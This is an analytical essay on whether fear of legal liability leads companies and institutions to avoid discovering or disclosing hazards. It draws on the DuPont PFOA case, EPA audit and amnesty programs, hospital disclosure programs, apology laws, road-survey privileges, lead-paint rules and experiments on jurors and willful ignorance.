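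That is about $6,200 a count, compared with $1.3 million for DuPont. The EPA audit terms waived the part of a penalty based on a violation's seriousness if a company voluntarily found, disclosed and corrected the violation. But the two cases are a poor test of how much voluntary disclosure saves a company, because 3M's audit covered all its regulated chemicals and many of the violations may have been much less serious than DuPont's.

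DuPont also received advice on influencing outside research. In a 2003 memo, a consulting firm called the Weinberg Group proposed that DuPont hire leading scientists, partly so that they could not work for the people suing it. The memo does not show whether DuPont accepted. Shapira and Zingales looked into why a journal withdrew a paper on PFOA after accepting it. The lead author, whom the claimants had hired, suspected pressure from DuPont, but Shapira and Zingales could not confirm this.

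### Whether polluting paid

In May 1984, after finding PFOA in local tap water, DuPont called a meeting of its business heads to decide whether to stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping, but the business heads worried about losing a very profitable product. DuPont carried on without the incinerator and more than doubled production.

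Shapira and Zingales calculate what each choice was worth at the time. They convert later payments into 1984 values, because a company can invest money it does not yet have to pay.

| Item | Value in 1984 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion | $100–200 million a year until 2013 |
| Incinerator | $18.8 million | $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run |
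| Harm to residents' health | $369 million | Six diseases among 70,000 people |
| Legal payments | About $100 million | Actual payments from 1997 to 2017 |

The incinerator was clearly worth its cost from society's point of view. The estimate of health costs looks too high, because it is based on 21 extra kidney cancers a year among 70,000 people, who would normally have about ten a year. But even a tenth of the estimate would be almost twice the cost of the incinerator.

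For DuPont's shareholders, whether the incinerator was worth buying depended on the probability that the company would have to pay. That probability multiplied by $100 million had to exceed $18.8 million, so it had to be above about 19%. This calculation ignores damage to DuPont's reputation and assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the claims. But the plant had been releasing PFOA since 1951, and the incinerator could not have undone that exposure, so the probability would have had to be even higher to justify buying it.

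Shapira and Zingales think that executives would have put the probability below 19%, because the claimants' success depended on four unlikely events. The claimants found a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies, and they obtained the candid emails. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Finally, the claimants' lawyers used settlement money to collect data for the C8 study instead of sharing the money out. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

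This calculation probably makes DuPont look safer than it was, because it covers only one sequence of events and somebody else might have exposed the company in another way. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they cannot confirm what probability the executives had in mind, but they report that company insiders in the 1980s called PFOA the "number one legal issue", so DuPont was at least aware of the danger.

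Admission cost depends on when a company has to pay as well as how much, and the long delay greatly reduced the threat to DuPont. In 2017 the company paid $670.7 million to settle the lawsuits that followed the C8 study. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, that payment was worth only $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had told residents about the contamination in 1984 and paid the same sum in 1990, the payment would have been worth $383 million in 1984. An earlier settlement would probably have been smaller, since people would have been exposed for fewer years, but secrecy could still save the company a great deal by postponing claims.

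Later settlements were larger. In June 2023 DuPont, Chemours and Corteva, the latter two having emerged from DuPont's reorganizations, agreed to pay $1.185 billion to US public water systems. Most of these systems were far from the West Virginia plant, but even attributing the whole sum to the 1984 decision would add only about $31 million to the legal payments in the table and lower the break-even probability to about 14%. In 2025 the three companies agreed to a New Jersey settlement worth up to $2 billion over 25 years. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay water systems at least $10.3 billion, and in 2025 to pay New Jersey up to $450 million. These sums are far larger than the EPA penalties of 2005 and 2006, but they came decades after the companies first knew of the hazards.

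Fear of lawsuits explains the paper-trail workshops much better than it explains the pollution. The 1984 decision is weak evidence that liability discourages safety, because DuPont's lawyers were among those who wanted to stop using PFOA, and the business heads overruled them to protect profits. Some of the business heads may also have believed the risk was small. The memo on the meeting records a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, although Shapira and Zingales say it left out important findings.

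### Making manufacturers test

Wagner proposes changing who has to prove causation. If a manufacturer had not run and published a minimal set of safety tests, a sick person would only have to show exposure to the product and a serious illness it might have caused. The court would then presume the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had done the minimal tests would face the ordinary rules. One that had tested its product thoroughly, published the results and found little risk would be immune from liability, even if later research showed the product was harmful.

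Judges may not know which tests are adequate, so Wagner suggests a national checklist, though a fixed list would require too much testing of some products and too little of others. Until a checklist exists, the minimum could be a single test on *Salmonella* bacteria, which is cheap and predicts fairly well whether a chemical causes cancer in rodents. The floor sealant company could meet this minimum without learning anything about kidney damage. Wagner also accepts that a manufacturer with a worrying first result would have little legal reason to investigate further, because the claimant would again have to prove causation.

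The presumption could also make companies pay for illnesses they did not cause. Wagner would give them five to ten years to prepare, let them test a product after being sued, and perhaps cap damages. The proposal would have done little about PFOA, because DuPont had already tested it extensively. But DuPont would have had to publish its minimal tests to keep the ordinary burden of proof on claimants.

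Lin's proposal has the advantage over Wagner's of letting courts order testing before anyone falls ill or can prove an injury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. Lin argues that failing to test a chemical should count as one because it puts public health at risk and leaves governments and individuals unable to protect themselves.

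But courts may be unwilling to extend public nuisance this far. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers, even though those drugs had done enormous harm. Judges would again have to choose suitable tests, this time for one chemical after another. Lin acknowledges that a law requiring comprehensive testing could be expensive and drive useful chemicals off the market, and court orders could do the same. Plaintiffs would also have to know that a chemical was in use before suing over it, and for decades people living near DuPont's plant had never heard of PFOA.

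*When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) proposes rewarding companies for testing instead. Dana's example is nanotechnology, which uses tiny particles whose health effects are often unknown. Suppose a skin cream containing these particles is harmful, and a very cheap test would reveal this while the cream is still on sale. If the company runs the test and withdraws the cream, it will owe its existing customers $3 million. If it doesn't test, there is a 0.7% chance that outsiders will discover the harm years later and the company will owe $400 million. The expected cost of not testing is therefore $2.8 million, so the company can expect to save $200,000 by not testing.

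Dana would remove the $3 million liability for companies that test both before and after a product goes on sale. If testing after sale were enough, some companies might drop their earlier tests and let customers bear the risk. Regulators would oversee the tests, and the public could see the main results. A company that hid a known danger or failed to act on it would get no protection.

One objection is that injured customers could lose their compensation. As an alternative, Dana suggests subsidizing companies' liability insurance. Customers could then still claim compensation, but taxpayers would bear some of the cost. Regulators might also accept poor tests, or let companies keep results secret as confidential business information.

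Liability relief would change few decisions if Dana's example is typical. The company in it would test without relief if the chance of outside discovery were above 0.75%. Relief also does not replace the sales a company loses when it withdraws a product. In 1984, withdrawal would have cost DuPont $100–200 million a year in profit, and the company was unwilling to spend even $1 million a year on an incinerator.

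## What happened when laws reduced the cost of admitting a problem

If fear of liability keeps hazards hidden, reducing the legal risk of admitting them should lead organizations to disclose more of them. US regulators, legislatures and hospitals have tried this with chemical studies, pollution, medical errors and dangerous roads. Some of their policies reduced the penalty for admitting a problem, and others kept the admission from being used as evidence in court. Because these protections weren't randomly assigned, the organizations that used them may have differed from others in ways that also affected what they disclosed.

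### The 1991 amnesty for overdue chemical studies

Long before it fined DuPont, the EPA suspected that chemical companies were holding back evidence of substantial risks. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the agency complained that some companies found serious effects, such as tumors in an animal study, and then discounted them after weighing other evidence on the chemical. Some companies replied that the agency had reinterpreted the law and that its very high fines discouraged them from auditing old studies. The maximum fine was $25,000 per day of violation, so a company could in theory be fined more than $9 million for a study that was a year overdue.

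The EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it offered companies a one-time deal. Those that signed up would search their files and hand over every study they should have reported. They would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. They had to agree that each failure to report a study was a violation and give up their right to a hearing. The agency warned that it intended to "actively pursue" violations by companies that didn't sign up.

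About 125 companies signed up for the amnesty and submitted thousands of studies, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). EPA's *Basic Information* gives a total of about 16,500 substantial-risk reports from 1977 to September 2006, including those from the amnesty. That averages roughly 570 a year, so even 2,000 studies would equal three and a half years of reports.

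The $1 million cap can explain only part of this response. A company needed at least 67 overdue studies to reach it, or 167 if they were all animal studies. A company with 20 animal studies paid $120,000 with or without the cap. One with 500 paid $1 million instead of $3 million and could add more studies at no extra charge, which gave it good reason to submit any doubtful ones. For most smaller companies, knowing the price of each study in advance probably mattered more than the cap.

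The EPA also announced the deal and the threat in the same notice, so nobody can tell how many studies would have arrived if it had offered only one of them. Some companies may not have realized that they had to report. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* traces the program to a realization that the agency and industry had understood the rule differently. The EPA sent participants a new reporting guide, but by December 1991 a group of them had asked for more guidance. The agency extended its original deadline, and the part of the program covering toxicity studies did not end until October 1992.

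Companies had already done these studies, so the amnesty is evidence about what they disclose, not whether they run tests. The agreement settled only what a company owed under the reporting rule, so a sick customer could still sue and look for the study in the agency's public files. Companies submitted thousands of studies anyway, which suggests that fear of regulatory fines had held these back more than fear of injury claims. But a company could ask the EPA to keep a chemical's name confidential and publish only a generic one, which would have made the study much harder for a claimant to use.

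How much harm the reports prevented is hard to determine. The EPA says many companies responded to data reported under the rule by warning workers, changing labels or even stopping production, but it does not say how many did so or whether they would have acted without the reporting. The agency also has to review the reports, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA Tackles Early Warning Alert System for Hazardous Chemicals* (2025) reports that it had only recently finished reviewing a backlog of more than 3,000.

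The EPA later used a similar cap in a single case. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard settled a 1998 complaint by paying $112,750 and promising to audit its other facilities. The settlement set a fixed penalty for each type of violation and capped the total at $600,000. The audit found enough violations to reach the cap. The case drew attention to a rule about notifying the agency of chemical exports, and companies then voluntarily disclosed about 10,000 violations of it. These violations were missing notices, which are much less embarrassing to disclose than a study showing birth defects.

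### Environmental audits

In 1993 Colorado proposed fining the brewer Coors about $1 million for air pollution that Coors had discovered through its own study and reported. The state eventually settled for $237,000. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that cases like this led companies to demand protection for violations they found themselves, some of which regulators might never have detected.

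More than twenty states eventually responded by passing audit privilege laws, immunity laws or both. An audit privilege keeps an environmental audit report out of discovery and evidence. Immunity removes the penalty for a violation that a company finds, reports and corrects. The EPA opposed both and issued its own policy in 1995. That policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*). It does not make the audit privileged. Hester (2022), in *Privilege by Design*, describes the result as a stalemate between state laws and federal policy, and proposes using experiments to work out what protection audits should have.

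If legal risk had been deterring companies from auditing, audits should have become more common in states that passed these laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed facilities to test this. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report that the laws had no impact on auditing or on the disclosure of violations. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which had campaigned against the laws, but the National Conference had no obvious reason to want this result. The survey relied on what managers were willing to say about their audits.

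Michigan's immunity law allows a more direct check, because a facility has to tell the state in advance that it plans an audit. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, used these notices to see which manufacturers audited themselves. Large facilities and those under stricter regulation were more likely to audit, while those with poor compliance records were less likely. Even with immunity available, the facilities with the most violations to find were apparently the least interested in auditing, although some may have audited without giving notice. The audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

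The evidence is better on who disclosed violations under the EPA's policy. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for special scrutiny. They found some evidence that state immunity laws increased disclosure, but none that audit privileges did. Stafford later found that frequently inspected hazardous waste facilities were also more likely to disclose. However, one analysis of companies' use of the policy found no link with inspections or enforcement. Such a link would fit the earlier calculation, in which forgiving past harm worked only when the company already feared that somebody else would find it.

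Pfaff and Sanchirico found that self-reported violations were mostly minor, and concerned emissions less often than the violations that the EPA found itself. Companies may have reported trivial violations and kept quiet about serious ones, since serious violations are expensive to correct and disclosing them can attract lawsuits that the EPA has no power to stop. Alternatively, audits may be good at finding missing paperwork, or companies with strong audit programs may have few serious violations left to find. The data don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has a list of the violations that companies found but did not report.

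*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, which could by itself have reduced the number of violations recorded. An earlier version of the study partly avoids this problem by counting abnormal events that released toxic pollution. It found that these became less common, but only among facilities that already had clean records.

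A facility that was about to improve anyway, perhaps because it had a new manager, may have been more willing to disclose its problems. Even if the policy did cause the improvement, it had the least effect on the facilities that most needed to improve. Stafford later found that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and that those with poor records benefited most. A company could therefore report a minor problem to reduce the chance that inspectors would find a serious one.

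### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospitals traditionally told doctors not to discuss errors with injured patients, for fear that a patient would repeat the conversation in court. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating injuries, telling patients what had gone wrong and offering compensation if the care had been unreasonable. If they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended any lawsuit. State law already required patients to give notice of a malpractice claim about six months before suing, which gave the hospitals time to investigate.

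*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by about 59%.

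The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospital. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years of the study, and the university was also trying to make its care safer. Still, the results make it hard to argue that admitting errors brings financial disaster. The university did not need a new law to protect its admissions. Hospitals seem to have overestimated the admission cost, at least for those prepared to pay what they owed.

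A later study of Massachusetts hospitals, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), did include comparison hospitals. It found better trends in new claims and legal defense costs at some of the hospitals that adopted a similar program. Most other outcomes showed no significant effect, and liability did not get worse at any of the hospitals. Much of the large fall at Michigan may therefore have had other causes.

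None of these figures shows whether staff looked harder for errors. The best evidence on that comes from a Chicago teaching hospital that adopted a program of disclosure and compensation. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert et al., 2016) found that incident reports by staff nearly doubled after the program began, while claims fell by half. The program also trained and encouraged staff to report incidents, so less fear of lawsuits was probably only part of the reason reports rose.

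Some of the savings may have come from paying patients less. At Michigan, compensation fell by about the same proportion as total costs, and by more than the number of claims, which suggests that the average claimant received less. Injuries may have become less serious, or some patients may have accepted quick offers for less than a court would have awarded. But many injured patients never sue, and some of them would have received nothing if the hospital had not told them about the error.

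### Apologies that courts cannot hear

Most states have passed apology laws, which are simpler than the Michigan program and stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Many protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened to you", while others also protect admissions of fault. Supporters expected doctors to talk more openly and patients to sue less.

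McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, compared how malpractice claims changed in states that adopted apology laws and in states that did not. They used eight years of records from a national malpractice insurer that covered 90% of US physicians in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for physicians who did not regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect for surgeons.

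Earlier research was more encouraging. Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, found that apology laws led to faster settlements and to smaller payments for the most severe injuries. But they used a federal database that records only paid claims. McMichael and colleagues also had data on claims that ended without payment, which matters if the laws affect how many patients sue.

Their explanation is that an apology can reveal a mistake the patient didn't know about. A patient who learns from an apology that a colon perforation was the doctor's mistake cannot repeat the apology to a jury, but can hire an expert who will reach the same conclusion from the medical records. Surgeons' mistakes may be more obvious to patients even without an apology. Ben-Shahar made a similar point about recalls, which alert past customers even if a court excludes the recall as evidence.

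The insurer's records do not show who apologized, so it is only an inference that more patients sued because doctors told them more. If that inference is right, the laws got doctors to talk but did not protect them from the resulting lawsuits. A doctor who noticed the extra lawsuits would have had good reason to stop apologizing. The Michigan program avoided this problem by offering money along with the explanation, so a patient who learned of an error could be compensated without suing.

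### Lists of dangerous roads

Governments can have the same reasons as companies to avoid listing hazards. Since 1973 the federal government has paid states to improve dangerous stretches of road, on condition that they survey their public roads and rank the hazardous places. States objected that injured drivers would use the surveys to show that officials had known about a danger and failed to fix it. No state can afford to fix every dangerous junction at once, so any accurate list will include places where people are injured before the work begins.

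In 1987, Congress barred the use of the surveys and the data behind them as evidence. It extended the protection to discovery in 1991, and in 1995 it made clear that the protection covered information agencies had collected as well as reports they had compiled.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State in July 1996. In April, the county had applied for federal money to improve the intersection, and the approval came three weeks after the crash. When Guillen asked for the intersection's accident history, the county refused. The Court held that Congress had the power to protect information agencies collected for the federal program, reasoning that Congress could reasonably expect the protection to lead to more diligent surveys, franker discussion of dangerous places and safer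 roads.

That ruling concerned what Congress could reasonably believe, so the Court did not have to decide whether the surveys had improved. A useful test would compare how many hazardous places states listed before and after 1987, preferably alongside the same comparison for similar information that Congress had left unprotected. Without such a test, the case is good evidence that officials said they feared liability, but it does little to show that the fear changed what they recorded. States also had to do the surveys to receive the money, so the protection may have made the surveys more thorough but was not the reason states did them.

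The Court interpreted the protection narrowly enough to leave Guillen some evidence. An accident report that the sheriff had made for law enforcement was still available from the sheriff, even if the road department had collected a copy for its funding application. A family could therefore reconstruct part of an intersection's history, but not obtain the county's own ranking of the danger, which would probably best show what officials knew.

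The protection did make it easier to tell the public which roads were dangerous. In 2005 Congress required each state to publish a report on at least 5% of its most dangerous locations. It also kept such reports out of court, so a driver who read that an intersection was among the worst in the state could not show the report to a jury. Congress dropped the reporting requirement in 2012.

### Lead paint and the owner who never tests

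The federal rule on lead paint does the opposite, because it places a duty on owners who know about a problem and gives them no protection in return. Lead can damage young children's brains, and many homes built before 1978 contain lead paint. A 1992 law does not require anyone to test for it, but anyone who sells or rents out a home that old must disclose any lead paint they know about and hand over any reports on it. An owner who knowingly breaks the rule can owe three times the buyer's or tenant's losses.

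A landlord who tests for lead and finds it has to tell every later tenant, and if a child falls ill, the report will be evidence of what the landlord knew. A landlord who never tests can truthfully tick the box on the disclosure form that says they know of no lead paint. But a certified inspection that finds no lead paint exempts a rental home from the disclosure rule, so an owner who expects a clean result has some reason to test. Buyers get ten days to arrange their own inspection, but tenants have no such right.

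State courts can make ignorance less attractive. In *Chapman v. Silber* (2001), New York's highest court held that a landlord who had never tested for lead could be liable to a poisoned child if, among other things, the landlord knew that the building was old, that paint was peeling and that a young child lived there.

The available evidence on testing comes mostly from cases where the government caught landlords breaking the disclosure rule. The EPA describes settlements that required testing and the removal of lead hazards in more than 10,000 apartments. Enforcement led to testing in these buildings, which the duty to disclose alone had not done. But the settlements do not show that landlords had avoided tests because of the rule. Testing costs money and removing lead paint costs much more, so many landlords would probably not have tested even if they could have kept the results secret.

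### More looking or only more telling?

| Measure | What it changed | Effect on looking | Effect on telling | What injured people lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 chemical amnesty | Fixed and capped fines for late reports | File searches, but no evidence of new tests | Thousands of old studies | No right to sue |
| EPA self-audit policy | Lower fines for disclosed and corrected violations | Unclear | Many disclosures, mostly minor | No right to sue |
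| State audit privilege | Kept audit reports out of court | No effect in the legislatures' survey | No effect found | Access to audit reports |
| Disclosure programs in hospitals | Offered payment with the admission | Incident reports nearly doubled at one hospital | More open by design | Possibly some compensation |
| Apology laws | Kept apologies out of court | Not measured | Probably some increase | Use of the apology as evidence |
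| Protection for road surveys | Kept surveys and their data out of court | Not measured | Published lists from 2005 to 2012 | Use of the surveys as evidence |
| Lead-paint disclosure | Made owners disclose what they know | Gives owners a reason not to test | Requires it, but only from owners who know | Warnings about untested homes |

Legal protection mostly led people to disclose information they already had. Chicago's incident reports are a partial exception, but they too usually describe something a nurse or doctor has already seen. This is a serious gap in the evidence for chosen ignorance, because a company that has decided not to run a study has no results to disclose. When organizations did look harder for problems, somebody had usually required them to. Hewlett-Packard audited its facilities under a settlement, and states surveyed their roads to get federal money.

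One reason may be that protection usually removes only part of the cost of finding a problem. The floor sealant company would still have to reformulate its product if the kidney study found harm. A facility that discloses a leak under the EPA's policy avoids the fine but still has to repair the leak, and the fine may be the smallest part of the total cost.

Keeping an admission out of court also seems less effective than reducing its cost. Researchers found some effect from audit immunity but none from audit privilege, and apology laws may even have increased lawsuits. An organization can expect little benefit from hiding the document if the patient or neighbor now knows what to look for. This comparison is only suggestive because the measures addressed very different problems and the studies varied in quality.

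Injured people lost least under the 1991 amnesty. It reduced fines owed to the government, left injured people's claims intact and gave them studies they could use in court. Guillen, by contrast, lost potentially important evidence under a law meant to make roads safer for other drivers.

Maryland's law required children with lead poisoning to give up much more. In 1994 the state offered landlords of old homes limited liability if they registered the homes and did specified work to reduce lead hazards. A landlord who qualified could offer a poisoned child's family up to $17,000 for medical and moving costs, and owe nothing more even if the family refused. Lead poisoning among Maryland children fell in later years, but it also fell across the country. In *Jackson v. Dackman* (2011), the state's highest court struck down the immunity because $17,000 was far too little for a child with permanent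 brain damage.

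## Experiments on jurors and on people who choose not to know

An experimenter can change one fact about a case and keep the rest the same, whereas a new law usually changes several things at once. Researchers have used experiments to test two parts of the argument about liability: whether jurors punish a company more for having studied a risk, and whether people avoid information that might oblige them to act even when nobody can sue them.

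### Mock jurors and the company that priced a life

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argues in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) that the award was so large partly because GM had compared the cost of a safer design with the risk of fire. According to his *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), GM had put the benefit of preventing deaths from fuel fires at $2.20 per new car, and the claimants said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

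Viscusi tested whether the analysis itself provokes jurors by giving 489 jury-eligible people a short written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company had kept the old design. Participants learned that courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the problem. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much.

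Participants read different versions. In one, the company had done no analysis and thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. In others, it had compared the cost of the safer design with the value of the lives it would save. One of these companies valued a life at $800,000, based on court awards, and another at $3 million, the figure federal road-safety regulators then used. By either figure, ten lives were worth less than $40 million.

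Viscusi (2002) added two versions in a follow-up study with 206 people. In the first, a staff engineer had done an analysis that played no part in the decision. In the second, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that it had chosen design changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
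|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | No lower | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that it did not use (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of its benefits (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Participants awarded more against a company that had analyzed the risk, and the most against the one that put the higher value on life. Viscusi suggests that participants used the $3 million as an anchor, a number people start from when they have little else to guide them, and wanted to exceed it. But not analyzing the risk gave the company little protection, since 85% of participants still wanted to punish it in that case.

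The effect on the size of awards is less certain than it appears from the medians. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson 2003) also reports geometric means, which give less weight to very large awards. By that measure, awards were one and a half times as high with an analysis as without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Putting a higher value on life raised awards by only 20%. People tend to choose round numbers, so a modest change in opinion could move the median a lot.

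The experiment also did not compare a company that knew about a risk with one that didn't. Even the company that did no analysis suspected some risk, and every company left the dangerous design in place. No participant judged a company that had tested its product and promptly fixed it. The results are therefore better evidence of how jurors react to a company that weighs lives against money than of how they react to safety testing.

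Some participants may have thought the company made the wrong decision. By 2015 the US Department of Transportation was valuing a life at $9.1 million. At that value the ten lives would have been worth $91 million, more than twice the cost of the safer design.

Feigenson suggests that participants who read about a car company, burn deaths and a cost calculation may also have been reacting to memories of the Ford Pinto scandal. In the 1970s Ford decided against an $11 safety change to the Pinto, although it expected the change to prevent almost two hundred burn deaths. If those memories did influence participants, jurors might react less strongly to a similar calculation about a floor sealant.

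In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considers whether hindsight explains Viscusi's results. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. But participants in every version knew about the deaths, and Viscusi did not show that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun thinks a conflict between the values behind risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame may partly explain the results.

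### How far real juries behave the same way

MacCoun accepts that experiments like this can show a bias exists, but not how large it is at trial. Feigenson cites a study of verdicts from 1988 to 1990 in which juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the products liability cases that claimants won. That is a tenth of the share in Viscusi's first version. Real cases vary much more, and most don't involve anything like a company's decision to accept ten deaths. Viscusi's participants also read a summary and answered alone. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that a mock trial without cross-examination may be a poor guide to a real one.

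Deliberation would not necessarily make jurors more lenient. In other experiments that Feigenson reviews, mock juries awarded more after discussing a case than their members had favored beforehand. Judges may restrain juries. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi (2000) found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors. When an airline declined a $2,000 repair that would have prevented an expected $1,500 of harm, 84% of mock jurors favored punitive damages, compared with about 30% of judges. But 69% of judges favored them in the version where 290 people died.

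Exxon helped fund the research program behind these studies. In 2008, in Exxon's challenge to punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on such research because of that funding. The Court's footnote, quoted in *Exxon-tainted research?*, names the book that reprints Viscusi's study. *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* (2010) argues that courts should judge studies by their reliability, validity and transparency, not only by who paid for them. That is a better test, but Viscusi's main result only partly passes it because the difference in awards was statistically weak.

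*A Large-Scale Online Mock Trial Experiment Sheds Light on the Practical Needs*, a litigation consultancy's study in The Jury Expert, reports contrasting evidence from 1,375 mock jurors. They watched forty minutes of argument about a boy injured by a ball hit with an aluminum bat. Those who sided with the boy mentioned the company's dishonesty seven times as often as the danger of the bat. A memo about keeping test data from the regulator particularly bothered them. In a related survey, nine in ten people wanted companies to test products more than they do, and a juror from a real trial complained that a company "did not do the research they should have done".

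Every mock juror in the bat case saw the same evidence, so the study can't show what would have happened if the company had never tested. It does suggest that jurors' anger at a company with bad test results depends heavily on what the company did with those results. In Viscusi's sequel, too, a good explanation brought the median award back to $1 million, the same as with no analysis. Viscusi nevertheless wants a safe harbor for analyses that follow federal methods. Under his proposal, the company could introduce an analysis showing that a safety measure was not worth its cost, but the claimant could not introduce it separately, so a claimant might never be able to show the jury that the company had expected people to die.

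### Turning down a free look

Even if juries do punish knowledge, a person may have other reasons to avoid it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a game in which one player chose how much money they and a stranger would receive. In the basic version, the player could take $6 and leave the stranger $1 (option A), or take $5 and give the stranger $5 (option B). About three-quarters of players chose B.

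Other players could see only their own payment. The stranger's payments followed one of two patterns, each equally likely:

| Option | Player receives | Stranger receives, pattern 1 | Stranger receives, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In pattern 1 the player faced the same choice as before, while in pattern 2 option A was better for both people. The player could click a button to find out which pattern applied, at no cost, and could still choose either option afterward. About 44% did not click. When pattern 1 applied, only 38% of players chose B, roughly half the share in the basic version.

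A player who cares only about money has no reason to click, because A always pays more. The important players are those who would have given up a dollar if they had known it would help the stranger, but preferred not to find out. About a quarter of players chose A even when they could see the consequences. If a similar share of the second group cared only about money, then about one player in five avoided the information for some other reason. This is a rough estimate from a small experiment.

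Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result when they repeated the game under double-blind conditions, so that the experimenters could not connect a choice with the person who made it. Fear of what the experimenters would think is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it. That drop is less than half the one in the original experiment, but the estimate is based on far more people.

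Some of the 40% may have been careless or in a hurry. But if everyone who avoided the information would have acted selfishly anyway, giving people the information would have made no difference. Vu thinks moral pressure can threaten people's self-image and encourage them to avoid information, so putting less moral emphasis on a decision might help. Vu adds that researchers still need to test this idea more systematically.

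Sharing a decision can have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version of the game, in which two people chose and the stranger lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each was much more likely to do so than someone deciding alone. Decisions about a product's safety usually involve more than two people.

### Whether observers excuse people who did not look

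Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added an observer who saw the player's decision and its results and could then punish the player. When the stranger lost out, observers punished players less if they had not looked than if they had looked and chosen the same option. The choice and the harm were the same in both cases, so this is a cleaner test than Viscusi's of whether people punish knowledge.

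Observers treated choosing not to know as an offense in itself, though a smaller one than knowingly causing harm. When the stranger happened to do well, they gave harsher punishments to players who had not looked than to those who had.

Tort law mostly lacks the second kind of punishment. If the sealant company skips its kidney study and the sealant turns out to be safe, no customer has an injury to sue over. A company that skips such studies for ten products may face claims over only one of them. A regulator that fined companies for not testing would come closer to what the observers did, because it could act whether or not anyone had fallen ill.

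### What carries over to firms

The players stood to lose a dollar, while a company that looks for a hazard may stand to lose hundreds of millions. Looking was free and gave a definite answer, unlike a two-year animal study. The observers also knew whether a player had looked, whereas claimants need discovery to learn what a company decided not to study, and even then may not find out.

The games also leave out the difficulty of proving causation, since everyone could see what the stranger lost and which choice caused it. When causation is hard to prove, ignorance can protect a company much better than it protected the players, who could only hope that observers would be lenient.

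Firms also have lawyers, who can warn them years ahead about how a document might look to a jury. That probably makes firms more sensitive to liability than the players were to punishment, and less influenced by guilt. Money does seem to weaken the wish not to know. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) found that some people would give up money to stay ignorant of a moral choice, but that many more looked when paid a small amount to do so.

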